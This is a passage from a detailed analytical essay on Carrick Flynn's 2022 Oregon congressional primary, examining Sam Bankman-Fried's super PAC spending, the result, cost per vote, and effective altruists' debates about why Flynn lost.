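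OpenSecrets' *Bankman-Fried, Sam*, which lists his super PAC donations from FEC data, shows no other gift from him to House Majority PAC in that election cycle. Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022) dated the disclosure to 20 April, but this must be a slip for 20 May, because the report the PAC filed on 20 April only ran to 31 March, according to the list of filings in ProPublica's *House Majority Pac*. Bloomberg noticed the gift on 21 May, and *Nancy Pelosi's House Majority PAC Received $6 Million From Crypto Billionaire* (Monahan, 2022) then connected it with the ads for Flynn. The PAC did not immediately respond to Monahan's questions.

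The records prove that a large gift came a week before the ads became public, but not that one was given in exchange for the other. There are good reasons to suspect an exchange, because the PAC seldom entered primaries, Democrats expected to hold the seat whoever won the nomination, and the group's explanation was vague. The $6 million was also 61% of what the PAC raised in April.

Other facts suggest that House Majority PAC did not back Flynn in exchange for Bankman-Fried's gift. It had $52.8 million in the bank at the end of March, so it did not need the gift to pay for the ads. Bankman-Fried had given $5.2 million to support Joe Biden in 2020 and had already given to the Democrats' Senate super PAC, so a large gift to its House counterpart was in character. A trade would also have been a bad deal for him on its face. Daily Kos' *A major Democratic group sold out to a crypto billionaire*,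 a hostile commentary that treats the trade as established, pointed out that he could have put another $1 million into Protect Our Future instead of giving away $6 million to get $1 million in ads. House Majority PAC may also have thought that Flynn was likely to win. Two veteran Democratic insiders in Oregon told Rodriguez that they were not entirely surprised by the choice, given how much mail and television advertising Flynn already had.

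A party group that has just received $6 million, and hopes for more, has a reason to do its donor a favour without being asked, so a trade need not have involved an explicit promise. Willamette Week's *Outside Spending Dominates in Oregon's Congressional Swing Districts* (2022) went further and stated that the prospect of $1 billion from Bankman-Fried had convinced Pelosi to support Flynn. But the podcast on which he mentioned that sum came out in late May, six weeks after the ads, so any earlier hint must have reached her another way, and nobody seems to have documented one. A favour to the donor is still a plausible explanation, and probably the most natural one, but it is unproven.

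### The attack on Salinas

In early May, Willamette Week described Flynn as leading the polls. Salinas's campaign then released a Public Policy Polling survey of 591 Democratic voters that had her ahead 18% to 14%, a lead within the margin of error. Among the few who had already returned their ballots, she led 39% to 23%. The poll deserves some caution because campaigns tend to publish only favorable ones, but nobody published an independent poll of the race.

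Protect Our Future began its attack on Salinas a few days later. A version on Facebook called her "a lobbyist for a corporation accused of driving up drug prices". She had been an Oregon vice president of the consulting firm Strategies 360 before entering the legislature. State disclosure records listed her in 2014 and 2015 as a lobbyist for Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits for insurers and employers, and for TransAlta, which owned a coal power plant.

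Her campaign manager, Shannon Geison, had already told HuffPost in April that the firm had put Salinas's name on those client lists by mistake and that Salinas had never advocated for either company. Geison responded to the ad by saying that Salinas had never advocated for a pharmaceutical company and had passed laws to lower drug prices. This denial was narrower than the first, since Express Scripts does not make drugs. The ad had some basis in the public record, but it presented a disputed listing as fact. It also attacked Salinas on a central issue of her campaign.

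Salinas quoted the attack in a fundraising email to supporters. The press treated it as a sign that the race was close and that Flynn's backers were worried. Until then, outside groups on both sides had run only positive ads.

The vote count is only weak evidence of how the attack affected voters. Early returns on election night, which in Oregon come largely from ballots that arrived early, had Salinas at 41% and Flynn at 19%. Her final share was about four points lower, and his was about half a point lower. The attack may therefore have lost Salinas some late votes, but it does not appear to have won any for Flynn. Her share could also have fallen because the ballots counted later came from different parts of the district.

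### The count

Ballotpedia's *Oregon's 6th Congressional District election, 2022 (May 17 Democratic primary)* gives the full result:

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Andrea Salinas | 26,101 | 36.8% |
| Carrick Flynn | 13,052 | 18.4% |
| Cody Reynolds | 7,951 | 11.2% |
| Loretta Smith | 7,064 | 10.0% |
| Matt West | 5,658 | 8.0% |
| Kathleen Harder | 5,510 | 7.8% |
| Teresa Alonso Leon | 4,626 | 6.5% |
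| Ricky Barajas | 292 | 0.4% |
| Greg Goodwin | 217 | 0.3% |
| Write-ins and others | 508 | 0.7% |
| Total | 70,979 | |

Salinas finished three votes short of exactly double Flynn's total.

CHC BOLD PAC (2022) celebrated a victory in which its side had been "outspent 13 to 1". That ratio is right if it compares all the outside money on Flynn's side with BOLD PAC's spending alone. Including the $199,137 that the League of Conservation Voters' super PAC spent for Salinas lowers it to about 11 to 1. Gallego told The Hill (*Hispanic Caucus takes a victory lap after underdog win in Oregon*, 2022) that House Majority PAC had "overplayed their hand" by assuming that his group would not respond.

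### What each vote cost

Dividing the money by the votes gives a striking figure. Protect Our Future's own spending comes to

$11,388,396 ÷ 13,052 = $873 per Flynn vote.

With the $846,000 from Justice Unites Us and the $939,477 from House Majority PAC, it comes to

$13,173,873 ÷ 13,052 = $1,009 per Flynn vote.

By the same calculation, outside groups spent $47 for each vote Salinas received. Reynolds, who paid for his own campaign, spent about $340 for each of his.

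These averages are a poor guide to what one more dollar would have done. They include votes that Flynn would have won without the money, from people who liked his biography or his views on pandemics. They also spread the effect evenly over the whole campaign, but the first ads probably did far more than the last, because an unknown candidate gains a lot from the first ad a voter sees and very little from the fortieth.

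Suppose, for illustration, that Flynn would have won 3,000 votes with no help from Protect Our Future, that its first $3 million brought him another 8,000, and that the remaining $8.4 million brought him 2,052. The average would still be $873 per vote, but the early spending would have cost $375 for each vote it added and the late spending about $4,100. A donor who used the average to plan future spending would badly misjudge both. The late money could even have lost him votes, if people were tired of the ads or resented them, and the average would be the same.

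The money spent attacking Salinas causes a further problem, since it was meant to reduce her vote. Flynn trailed by 13,049 votes, so he could have won by gaining 13,050 new supporters or by persuading 6,525 of hers to switch to him. Opponents also react to spending. BOLD PAC's $1 million was a response to House Majority PAC's spending, so the effect of House Majority PAC's ads for Flynn includes whatever BOLD PAC's ads did for Salinas.

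### After the primary

Flynn conceded shortly before 10 pm on 17 May. He congratulated Salinas, offered her his full support and promised to volunteer for her campaign by knocking on doors and calling voters, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas*. House Majority PAC (2022) congratulated her the next day and called her a strong nominee.

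It then spent $1,540,891 on the general election in the district, more than it had spent on Flynn. Protect Our Future spent nothing there after the primary. Salinas faced Mike Erickson, a businessman who had run for Congress twice before. She won in November by about two points, according to *OR-06* on the election data site Akashic, and voters re-elected her in 2024.

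## The view that the candidate was wrong for the district

Some observers think money can win a House primary but Bankman-Fried spent it on the wrong candidate. The fullest version of this view is *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* (Eth, 2022), which Daniel Eth posted on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 18 May, the day after the vote. Eth worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Flynn had been an affiliate. He had donated the legal maximum to the campaign and still thought Flynn was right to run, since congressional seats seldom open.

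### What Flynn lacked

Eth listed what had counted against Flynn. Local political figures fought him because he had no connections among them. He made damaging misstatements because he had little practice at talking like a politician. He had moved back to Oregon only in 2020, which made some voters sceptical. All of this led to bad press, and BOLD PAC's $1 million helped Salinas. Eth's first lesson was that effective altruists could compete for open seats, and that a future candidate could avoid most of these problems by preparing years ahead. He thought Flynn would probably have won if he had held local office first.

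The second lesson was that a political record matters most for a candidate backed by a rich super PAC. Voters who see millions of dollars' worth of ads wonder what the donor wants, and a newcomer can offer them little except assurances. If Flynn had spent a few years in local office working on pandemic preparedness and the social safety net, voters could have judged his priorities by what he had done, and local officials could have vouched for him.

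Eth's third lesson was that recent ties to a place matter more than old ones. Flynn grew up in Oregon, and teachers at his old school remembered him fondly. As far as Eth could tell, none of the other candidates had grown up in the state, yet people portrayed Flynn as the outsider. Eth concluded that a candidate who has just returned to their hometown is probably worse placed than one who settled there as an adult and got involved in the community.

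The fourth lesson was to vote in every election. Flynn had voted in two of 30 elections, and his critics made this one of their main lines of attack. Anyone can look up whether an American has voted, and Eth thought voting takes so little effort that anyone who might run for office should always do it.

A commenter called _pk agreed with all four lessons but thought they were really about being ready for the job. Someone who has lived in a district for years knows what is going on there and whom to call when a new problem comes up, and local office teaches a politician how committees work. If that is right, voters who held Flynn's thin record against him had a sensible reason. Another commenter, Matthew Dahlhausen, found the lessons obvious and wrote that ten minutes of searching for tips on running for Congress had turned up most of them, so Flynn's backers could probably have learned them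 before spending the money.

### How he looked from Oregon

Carol Greenough, a Democratic organiser in the district whose group had sponsored a forum with Flynn, replied to Eth that people in the discussion showed little awareness of the campaign on the ground. Flynn had "remained an enigma to the voters", she wrote, although there were often three ads for him in an hour of television. Flynn made much the same claims about his health work on his website as Snyder-Beattie had on the Forum, and people asked her what he had actually done and whom he had worked with.

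Greenough also thought Flynn's opponents were better qualified. Salinas had worked on health care, the environment and gun safety in the legislature, and two of the nine candidates had spent years as congressional aides. Flynn promised to defend reproductive rights without saying how. By Greenough's count, fewer than ten Oregonians outside his family had given to his campaign, while Salinas had received more than 750 contributions from within the state.

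Commentators with less of a stake in the race said similar things. In *Other view*, an Oregon newspaper column, Stapilus (2022) wrote that Flynn had almost no local contacts or organised support and "showed no distinctive issues or talking points". He argued that candidates usually win primaries by appealing to the core of their party, and pointed out that Kurt Schrader, a moderate Democrat with seven terms in Congress, was losing his primary in the same week's count. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reported that few locals had heard of Flynn or spoken to him, and that this, along with the expensive ads and the cryptocurrency connection, raised suspicions that he was a tool of outside interests.

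In Slow Boring's *Understanding Effective Altruism's move into politics*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias contrasted "a political neophyte" with a well-qualified state legislator. He praised Eth's post but thought the more important lesson was Flynn's image as the crypto candidate.

### Trevor Klee and the Brexit comparison

Trevor Klee, an entrepreneur sympathetic to effective altruism, wrote a harsher analysis after the primary. He compared Flynn's campaign with Dominic Cummings's account of directing Vote Leave, which won Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Vote Leave had £13.7 million for an entire country, while Klee put the spending on Flynn at about $14 million for one district.

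One of Cummings's rules was that campaigns can use existing public concerns but cannot create new ones. He cared most about political control, but his polling showed that voters worried about immigration and the health service, so Vote Leave talked about those. Klee thought Flynn had done the reverse by making pandemic prevention one of his main issues, and argued that if voters cared about it, other politicians would already be campaigning on it. Klee would have had Flynn campaign on health care, abortion rights and the minimum wage, and then work quietly on pandemics in Congress.

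Cummings also kept unsuitable people out of the spotlight, and Klee considered Flynn unsuitable for this district. Nobody there knew him, and Klee doubted that a "cerebral nerd" would appeal to farmers and loggers. He guessed that nobody had tested Flynn's messages on focus groups or measured which ads worked.

Klee wrongly wrote that Salinas had never run for election, when she was a three-term state representative, and that Flynn came back only to run for Congress, when he had moved home in 2020, before Oregon gained the seat. The criticism of the message fits Flynn's website and interviews better than the advertising, since Protect Our Future's ads were mostly about Medicare, Social Security and jobs. If the problem had been that Oregonians disliked hearing about pandemics, these ads should have done better than they did. Greenough's complaint that voters could not tell what Flynn stood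 for seems more accurate. Flynn could not legally direct most of the money, so Klee's doubts about how carefully anyone spent it apply mainly to the PAC.

### The PAC's other candidates

To argue that Flynn's inexperience mattered more than the size of his backing, Eth compared him with several other candidates Bankman-Fried had supported that year, all with more political experience. Their opponents also called them tools of the cryptocurrency industry, but the charge mostly had little effect, and the local media did not take it up as they had in Oregon. Several of these candidates had already won their primaries or looked very likely to.

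Flynn got far more money than the other candidates. Eth estimated that one of them got about $2 million in support and four got about $1 million each. He doubted that the extra money explained the difference, citing scope neglect, the tendency of emotional reactions to barely change as a number grows. A voter who resents a billionaire spending $10 million on a race would probably resent $2 million almost as much. Eth accepted that Flynn might have been unlucky, but thought this unlikely to be the main reason.

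The comparison is weaker than it looks, because some of the other candidates had much more than local experience. Willamette Week's *Where Else Sam Bankman-Fried Has Scattered His Cryptocurrency Fortune* (2022) listed the PAC's spending by race in the week before the Oregon vote. The PAC spent $1.9 million on Lucy McBath, a sitting congresswoman from Georgia whom redistricting had forced into a primary against another incumbent. The next race listed, in Ohio, also involved a sitting member of Congress. Voters already know members of Congress, who can defend themselves with their records. Their success suggests that established politicians can win despite cryptocurrency backing, but it is much weaker evidence of how a former city councillor with $10 million behind them would do.

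Flynn was both the least experienced of these candidates and by far the most heavily funded, so either difference could explain why the attacks hurt him more. Eth's comparison included no newcomer with $2 million or experienced local politician with $10 million, so it could not separate the two explanations.

Joseph Richardson, a commenter, agreed that voters probably ignore the exact sum but thought its relative size could still matter. It was unusual for one donor to provide nearly all the money behind a well-funded candidate, which made the attacks more effective. The race also became the most expensive House primary in the country, which drew national reporters and may have prompted other groups to help Flynn's rivals. Scope neglect is a claim about ordinary voters, but journalists and party organisations do pay attention to the totals.

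### Whether inexperience still loses primaries

Political scientists usually treat previous elected office as the sign of a strong candidate. In *Evaluating (in)experience in congressional elections*, Porter and Treul (2024) tested whether it still gives an advantage, using data on everyone who appeared on a House ballot between 1980 and 2020. Three-quarters of newly elected members from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s had held elected office before, compared with half of those from 2016 to 2020. Experienced candidates were increasingly losing nominations for open seats in safe districts to amateurs, who by then made up most of the top fundraisers.

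A newcomer running for an open, Democratic-leaning seat in 2022 was therefore not an absurd choice. But the trend favoured Flynn less than it might seem. Among Democrats, Porter and Treul found that women and non-white candidates had an advantage, and most of those who were winning had never held office. Flynn was a white man running against a Latina state legislator. Brookings' *How inexperienced candidates and primary challenges are making Republicans the protest party* (2020), which covers House races from 1990 to 2016, found that mainly Republicans were turning away from experienced politicians. Oregon had also rarely sent newcomers to Congress.

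Flynn's lack of Oregon donors may not have been fatal either. Porter and Steelman (2023), in *No Experience Required*, found that from 2016 to 2020 newcomers were more likely to win primaries when they raised more early money from outside their district. In earlier elections, early money from inside the district had been the best predictor. Outside donations might help newcomers win, or donors around the country might notice those already doing well. Flynn's out-of-state donors came largely from a movement he belonged to, so their support was a weaker sign of his appeal to voters.

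On this evidence, Flynn's lack of any experience in office does not explain much by itself. The case against him is stronger when it includes his long absence, his lack of local allies and how few people in the district had met him.

### How close he came

Eth found it encouraging that Flynn had come second out of nine with so much against him, and thought he could have won if a few important things had gone differently. Lakin, a commenter, replied that Flynn had received only half as many votes as the winner, so it was hard to learn much from the result. The New Republic wrote that Flynn had lost "badly".

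Flynn had about $13 million of outside money behind him and finished second in a field of nine with 18.4% of the vote. He was 18 points behind Salinas and closer to third place than to first. The other seven candidates shared 44%, and an even split among all nine would have given each 11%.

He might have picked up some of that 44% if fewer people had run, but Greenough thought he would have lost by even more, because the split field gave him a chance. A poll gives her some support. Michael Chen, who had volunteered for Flynn, pointed out after the election that 26% of voters in the survey showing Salinas narrowly ahead had an unfavourable opinion of Flynn, compared with 7% for Salinas. Supporters of the other candidates were probably more likely to move to Salinas than to Flynn. However, the poll was from Salinas's campaign, and Chen had kept quiet about his concerns during the race for fear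 of hurting Flynn's chances.

Yglesias defended the more hopeful reading in a comment on Eth's post. He argued that Salinas could afford to compete because BOLD PAC was determined to elect a Hispanic Democrat and this was the only promising open seat that year. Against a white state legislator, he thought, heavy advertising that went unanswered might have worked, so a Flynn victory "does not require particularly large changes". _pk disputed this, saying that BOLD PAC started spending only after House Majority PAC had entered the race for Flynn, when Salinas was already leading or level.

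Ryan Carey, another commenter, doubted that BOLD PAC's money could explain a two-to-one defeat. He guessed that each election cycle has only about 50 competitive primaries without an incumbent, and that many of them include an opponent as strong as Salinas. In hindsight, he put Flynn's chance of winning at about 10%. The size of the margin makes Carey's reading more convincing, although a single result can't establish the odds.

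### The 30% estimate

Eth also used Flynn's result to assess the prospects of effective altruists in general. He argued that Flynn's handicaps were mostly avoidable and that Flynn had no comparable advantages that other effective altruists would lack. Flynn was unusually selfless and intelligent, but voters did not seem to give this much weight, and he was not unusually charismatic for an effective altruist. Eth's best guess was that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have "at least a decent shot (say, >20%)" of reaching Congress if they dedicated themselves to their local community and practised the right communication skills.

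This leaves out Flynn's biggest advantage, the most expensive advertising campaign in any House primary. Eth may have assumed that future candidates could get similar backing, but no donor could have provided it for more than a few of them. A reader asked in June how he arrived at the 30% figure and apparently received no answer.

Eth also gave no base rate, meaning the share of similar people who have succeeded in the past. The movement already had a rough one. 80,000 Hours' *What are your chances of getting elected to Congress, if you try?* (2015) worked it out for graduates of Harvard Law School:

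- About 20,000 living graduates were between 40 and 75, and 18 of them were in Congress, or roughly 1 in 1,100.
- Members served 12 years on average, so seats turned over about three times during the 35 years in which a person might plausibly run. This raised the chance of ever serving to about 1 in 375.
- Contacts at the school guessed that between 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 graduates would seriously consider running. If all the successful ones came from that group, its members had a chance of between 1 in 8 and 1 in 12.

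The result for Yale, where Flynn studied, was within a factor of two of this. The chance was about 1 in 40 for congressional staff who hoped to be elected, and probably lower than 1 in 100 for most people without such a background.

Eth was therefore giving nearly a third of a movement better odds than ambitious Harvard lawyers had. The two figures are not quite comparable, because some of the lawyers considered running but never tried, while Eth was imagining people who spent years preparing. Years of preparation could justify a higher number, but he would have needed evidence about people who had done it, including those who lost. Carey claimed more narrowly that someone who first served a term in the state legislature could have a better than 30% chance in a credible run for Congress. This is easier to believe, since about half the members of Congress in 2015 had been state legislators,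 but the candidate has to win the state seat first.

*EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* (2022), a Forum post from that July, argued against running better candidates. It said that effective altruists tend not to have the backgrounds or personalities that win elections, and that many of them would compete for the same seats because they live in a small number of congressional districts. It proposed influencing politicians already in office instead. Greenough had suggested much the same, arguing that the around 450 people outside Oregon who gave to Flynn's campaign would have done more for pandemic preparedness by spending the money on winning Salinas over.

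80,000 Hours now encourages some of its readers to run for office. Its current guide, *US electoral politics*, recommends looking first at lower offices such as state legislatures, where some seats are uncontested. It says that a candidate's quality and a campaign's competence often matter more than money, and warns that most campaigns lose.

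## The view that the money itself did the damage

Many Democrats in the district and some effective altruists thought that even a stronger candidate might have struggled with this much money from one person behind them. In their view, Protect Our Future's spending made Flynn look bought, crowded out what he said about himself, turned his rivals against him, and later harmed the woman who beat him.

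Carol Greenough made this case most fully in her reply to Eth five days after the vote. She was a Democratic house district leader in part of the new district and co-chaired the county party's campaign committee. She backed Salinas, and gave more to her during the primary than she had ever given to a campaign. But she had talked to voters in the district, which few of the people discussing the result online had done.

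### How the money could have hurt Flynn

Greenough blamed Flynn for part of the confusion about who he was, because he had passed up several chances to explain himself. Jamie, a commenter who grew up in the district, agreed and added that because Flynn had not defined himself, the apparent cryptocurrency backing "did the defining for him".

The law made this worse because its rules on republishing a campaign's footage give outside groups a reason to feature speakers other than the candidate. Several ads for Flynn featured local supporters. Michael Chen, the Flynn volunteer, had read complaints from people who had seen all the ads and never heard Flynn speak. Flynn could respond only with his own campaign's $1.1 million, so most of what voters heard about him came from people he could not legally brief.

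The volume of advertising put some people off. A reader of *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* collected reactions from Twitter. One person, who had received Flynn flyers several times a week for months, wrote, "Made me 100% sure I wasn't going to vote for him." Another, who had voted for Salinas, thought a little more restraint might have fooled people. Chen found the comments on Oregon's Reddit forums overwhelmingly negative. People who post about political ads are usually the most annoyed, and many of them may never have considered voting for Flynn. The poll in which 26% of voters disliked him is better evidence, though it doesn't show how much of that dislike came from the ads rather than the spotted owl or his voting record.

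Flynn's supporters noticed the problem before the vote. In *Why helping the Flynn campaign is especially useful right now*, a Forum thread from the last days of the race, one person asked when more advertising would start to push people towards Flynn's opponents. The same person suggested that Flynn or Bankman-Fried speak to voters directly, admit how many ads there were and explain why the stakes seemed to justify them. Neither appears to have done this.

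The money may also have hidden how little local support Flynn had. Greenough was surprised that Flynn's donors had paid so little attention to how few Oregonians had given to him. A candidate who depends on small local gifts has to go out and meet people, and learns early if they are not interested. Flynn did not need those gifts, and he did not need many volunteers either, since Justice Unites Us paid for canvassers. Chen thought the campaign had few volunteers until about a week before the vote.

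Six of Flynn's rivals, who might otherwise have been criticising one another, jointly protested against House Majority PAC's ads. A commenter from Puck, a news site that had just published an article about the PAC, thought the donations had to some extent backfired, because the main story about Flynn in the local press was how much he was getting from a cryptocurrency billionaire in the Bahamas. Another commenter argued more generally that most campaign money pays for a story about the candidate, and that it becomes a liability when attention shifts to the money itself.

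The commenter from Puck did not think Flynn would have done better with no money, but wondered how he would have done with $2 million. This is the most convincing version of the argument. Flynn was unknown in February and probably would not have come second without advertising, but there is much less reason to think the last several million dollars helped him.

### The attack on Salinas

Greenough called the PAC's late attack on Salinas "clearly false". Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Eth's post, tracked down what seemed to be the four sources cited in one of the ads:

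- An article saying that Salinas had worked for a chemical manufacturers' trade association for a year in the 1990s.
- An article describing her as a lobbyist for public employee unions and other left-leaning groups in about 2013 and 2014. The ad cited it beside the words "Drug Company Lobbyist".
- A report that insurers' drug costs had risen by 23% between 2013 and 2014, which did not mention her.
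- A list of everyone who had given to her campaigns.

Finnveden's best guess was that the ad's makers had Express Scripts in mind. Express Scripts was one of 11 clients listed for Salinas in 2014, and it gave her campaign $250 in 2018. He judged the ad "very misleading". There was a dispute over whether her firm had listed the client by mistake, but even if the listing was right, the article on screen did not support the words next to it.

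Several effective altruists were unhappy to read this. Linch, who had thought the complaints overblown, now agreed with them and did not want to be associated with such misleading claims. Another commenter, timunderwood, guessed that Bankman-Fried's money had gone to consultants who did their usual job unsupervised, and thought a reputation for never misleading voters might even be a political advantage.

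Greenough argued that the attack worked against the PAC's purpose, because people who come to see government as corrupt and inept are less likely to trust it to prevent a pandemic. She also feared that the ads would help the Republican in November, and that Salinas's supporters had less to give after paying to answer them. She herself had helped pay for a cheap ad in reply and so could not afford her usual donation in the autumn.

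Salinas won the general election by more than 7,000 votes. The DCCC, which runs House Democrats' election campaigns, later pointed out that she had first had to rebuild from a contested primary. Her margin of about two points was well below Biden's 13 in the same district, but Biden was unpopular that year and her opponent was spending his own fortune on the race. Greenough conceded that donations like hers probably made little difference next to those of the large PACs. The primary may have hurt Salinas's general election campaign, but there is no good evidence that the harm was large.

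That autumn Flynn gave Salinas the maximum $2,900, said publicly that he had earned less than $45,000 the year before, and urged his followers to donate too.

### Lobbying the winner

A donor whose money would make a candidate look bought can instead let the district choose and then lobby whoever wins. Greenough had worked on both elections and lobbying, and thought lobbying could be very effective with a politician who shared the lobbyist's values. Her experience was mostly in state politics, where new members can seldom get much done. She preferred to spend time with committee chairs, who control the agenda, and to become a source of information they could rely on.

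An Oregonian had made a similar argument in the thread before the vote, saying that for what Flynn's backers had spent, they could have rented an office and paid Flynn, along with an experienced lobbyist and support staff, for several years. If such an office cost $1.5 million a year, Protect Our Future's $11.4 million would have funded it for more than seven years.

A reader, AllAmericanBreakfast, asked Greenough whether she had data showing that lobbying works better than electing a sympathetic candidate. She could offer only her experience. Max Daniel doubted that spending money to win over Salinas would have done as much for pandemic preparedness. Jamie thought money could well do more than lobbying if it backed a candidate with deep local ties and a political record, but Flynn had neither.

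The reply to the Oregonian was much the same as Bankman-Fried's argument that the issue lacked a champion in Congress. It added that Congress had cut pandemic prevention funding despite some lobbying against the cut. Bankman-Fried and his brother turned to elections after their direct lobbying for pandemic funding had largely failed, according to an article by Theodore Schleifer of Puck quoted on the Election Law Blog.

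This is some evidence against the critics, but one failed effort to get funding from one Congress does not show that a new member would have succeeded. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* argued that Flynn's election would probably have done little for the $65 billion plan. Republicans won the House that November, so he would have spent his first term in the minority. Neither side had much beyond anecdotes, and the person asking for data could have asked Flynn's donors for it too.

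Salinas was a better prospect for lobbying than most new members. Greenough spoke to her before the general election and reported that she would welcome advice on pandemic legislation from Flynn or other experts. She had been vice chair of the health care committee in the Oregon House, and had worked for two US senators and two members of the House. In Congress she has sat on the Agriculture Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to COIN Oregon's *OR-6 Candidate Comparison*. The science committee oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes much of the federal government's technical guidance on AI. Most public health bills go through a different committee, Energy and Commerce, so her seats gave her a better opening on AI than on pandemics. They don't show how she has used that opening.

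### What the donor wanted

Flynn's defenders thought that critics who accused a cryptocurrency tycoon of buying a seat were wrong about Bankman-Fried's motive. Gabe Bankman-Fried told VanderHart that Flynn was "one of the few people who cared about pandemics before Covid". He said he could not comment on the super PAC's choices, but that his brother and many other philanthropists were very concerned about biosecurity.

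The PAC's other choices give this some support. Its spokesman told The Hill that an interest in pandemic preparedness linked its candidates (*Mystery PAC backed by crypto billionaire wants to stop next COVID*). Valerie Foushee in North Carolina and Morgan McGarvey in Kentucky had made the subject a key part of their platforms, and Lucy McBath had recently helped secure new funding for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

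Neil Sinhababu, a philosopher who had donated to Flynn, defended the money even though he thought Bitcoin looked like a useless bubble. He considered pandemic prevention one of the things the world most needed, so turning Bitcoin into that was "trash becoming treasure". He also understood why people who feared cryptocurrency billionaires saw it differently.

In Slow Boring, Yglesias argued from Bankman-Fried's life that his cryptocurrency businesses existed to pay for his altruism, rather than the other way round. Bankman-Fried's mother was a leading defender of consequentialism, the view that the results of an act determine whether it is right. As a student he met Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism who was then encouraging people to earn to give. Bankman-Fried then took a job in finance and gave half his salary to animal charities. Yglesias disclosed that he was friendly with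 some of Bankman-Fried's political staff.

He also saw that this might not reassure anyone, since a person who runs an exchange to save humanity might lobby for it more ruthlessly than someone who just wants to be rich. One subscriber replied that people who see cryptocurrency as a Ponzi scheme find it hard to believe that those who profit from it are genuine altruists.

There was also evidence that Bankman-Fried had commercial motives. He had given $2 million to an industry PAC that aimed to elect candidates friendly to cryptocurrency (NBC News, *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused*). His personal donations went to a wide range of politicians, as is common for businesses that want access. The White House press secretary said that his meetings there had covered both pandemic prevention and cryptocurrency (CryptoSlate, *White House says SBF meetings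 concerned pandemic prevention, not just crypto*). After FTX failed, prosecutors alleged that he had steered tens of millions of dollars in illegal contributions to both parties to buy influence over cryptocurrency regulation. Prosecutors dropped the campaign finance charge (Public Citizen, *Cryptobros United*).

Bankman-Fried probably wanted both things, from different donations. Backing Flynn makes little sense as a way to advance cryptocurrency interests, since he had no policy on the subject and two of his rivals, Cody Reynolds and Matt West, had made their fortunes in it. A donor looking for a friendly vote on regulation could have backed either of them.

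Even if Flynn's benefactor supported him only because of pandemics, a new member in Flynn's position would have had reason to listen when that benefactor called about cryptocurrency. The Oregonian in the thread before the vote pointed out that Flynn would "very visibly owe his win" to one very rich person who was almost certain to have business before the next Congress. When someone objected that the law caps individual gifts at $5,800, the Oregonian explained what a super PAC was.

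Bankman-Fried had thought about bad publicity and accepted it. He said on a podcast that if the goal is to do good, "there's a limit to how much it makes sense to worry about the PR". But much of the bad publicity in this race fell on Flynn.

### The crypto label and the link to effective altruism

Before the race, Eth had heard some effective altruists worry that a link to the movement would make any candidate lose. They feared that voters would reject someone who valued foreigners' lives as much as Americans', see vegans as weak, and be put off by some of the movement's stranger beliefs. Flynn was a good test of these fears because he had worked in Africa and Asia, he and his wife were publicly vegan, and he had written about superintelligent AI with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Snyder-Beattie's post had asked effective altruists to support him as one of their own, and political reporters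 had found it.

As far as Eth could see, Flynn's ties to effective altruism did not hurt him. His opponents did not use them, and two major articles that discussed the movement were mostly positive about it. The ties did not seem to help either, though some people had hoped voters would admire a candidate who lived modestly and gave to charity. The cryptocurrency connection did more damage than Eth had expected, although he thought it was much weaker than it appeared. He also inferred that bad press for a candidate or donor need not become bad press for effective altruism.

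One race is weak evidence that the money itself did the damage. The money was easier for Flynn's opponents to attack than his beliefs, and a commenter suggested that the attention to it might have shielded the movement from harder questions. If so, a candidate with the same beliefs but without a billionaire's backing might face those questions. The movement's priorities may also have put voters off, even if no one said so. MIT Technology Review reported that Flynn's focus on pandemics and other disasters struck many Oregonians as "far-fetched and foreign", even during COVID.

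Yglesias thought the two labels were connected. Flynn's campaign talked about pandemics but said little about effective altruism until the last weeks, which was reasonable because most voters did not know the idea and might find it weird. But people were bound to wonder why someone was spending $12 million on a House race, and effective altruism was most of the answer. Yglesias thought Bankman-Fried would eventually have to persuade people that his agenda was what he said it was.

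One reader of Eth's post thought Flynn came across as inauthentic because he played down his real motives, and that explaining them would have been bolder. Another objected that Flynn had run openly on pandemic preparedness and had said repeatedly that he was not a "crypto guy". A third suggested that he could have promised to stay off committees that regulate cryptocurrency, or to abstain from every vote on it. Such a promise would have been more convincing than what he did say, because a politician with no policy on cryptocurrency can later adopt the donor's, while breaking a public promise to abstain would be embarrassing. Flynn would also have given up almost nothing by making it, if he cared as little about the subject as Eth believed.

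### One donor or a dozen

A reader of Yglesias's article suggested that a super PAC with $1 million each from 12 people who had got rich in different ways would be more credible than one with a single donor. The total would be about the same as Bankman-Fried's money in Oregon. The donors would share few business interests, so voters would have less reason to suspect that the cause was a cover for something else.

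Bankman-Fried had supplied about 82% of what Protect Our Future raised by the end of June. One commenter on Eth's post, who had political experience, said that it feels like a big deal when one person provides more than about half the money, but that complaints about a smaller share sound like sour grapes. This was a personal reaction, and experiments that tell voters who paid for an ad are a better way to find out what voters mind.

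Yglesias instead proposed backing candidates in more races, with less money for each. This would make the spending in any one district less conspicuous and reduce the harm if an opponent turned out to have a determined backer such as BOLD PAC. But every candidate would still have to answer questions about the same billionaire.

Neither idea would satisfy Matthew Dahlhausen, who objected to billionaires buying political power at all, including "our" billionaire. He wanted effective altruists to become a constituency that lawmakers had reason to listen to. Oregonians who resented outside money of any kind might also have seen little difference between twelve rich outsiders and one. Flynn's own campaign already had hundreds of donors, and the local press reported how few of them lived in the state.

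A group of 12 would also have been harder to assemble, because its members would all have had to care about pandemic prevention, agree on a little-known candidate, and donate in time. With one main donor, Protect Our Future could buy its first ads three weeks after Flynn entered the race.

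## The view that it was a reasonable bet that lost

Many of Flynn's donors knew he could easily lose. Donors who judge a gift by its expected value accept that many good bets fail, so in their view his loss does not show that giving was a mistake. One commenter who recommended giving in February thought Flynn would very likely lose, but expected a few out of ten or twenty such bets to succeed.

Individual effective altruists gave about $900,000 to Flynn's campaign, according to Zach Stein-Perlman, a Forum user who follows elections closely. Protect Our Future spent more than twelve times as much. The case for the individual gifts was better than the case for Protect Our Future's spending, and the person who made it published his reasoning.

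### The case for a $2,900 gift

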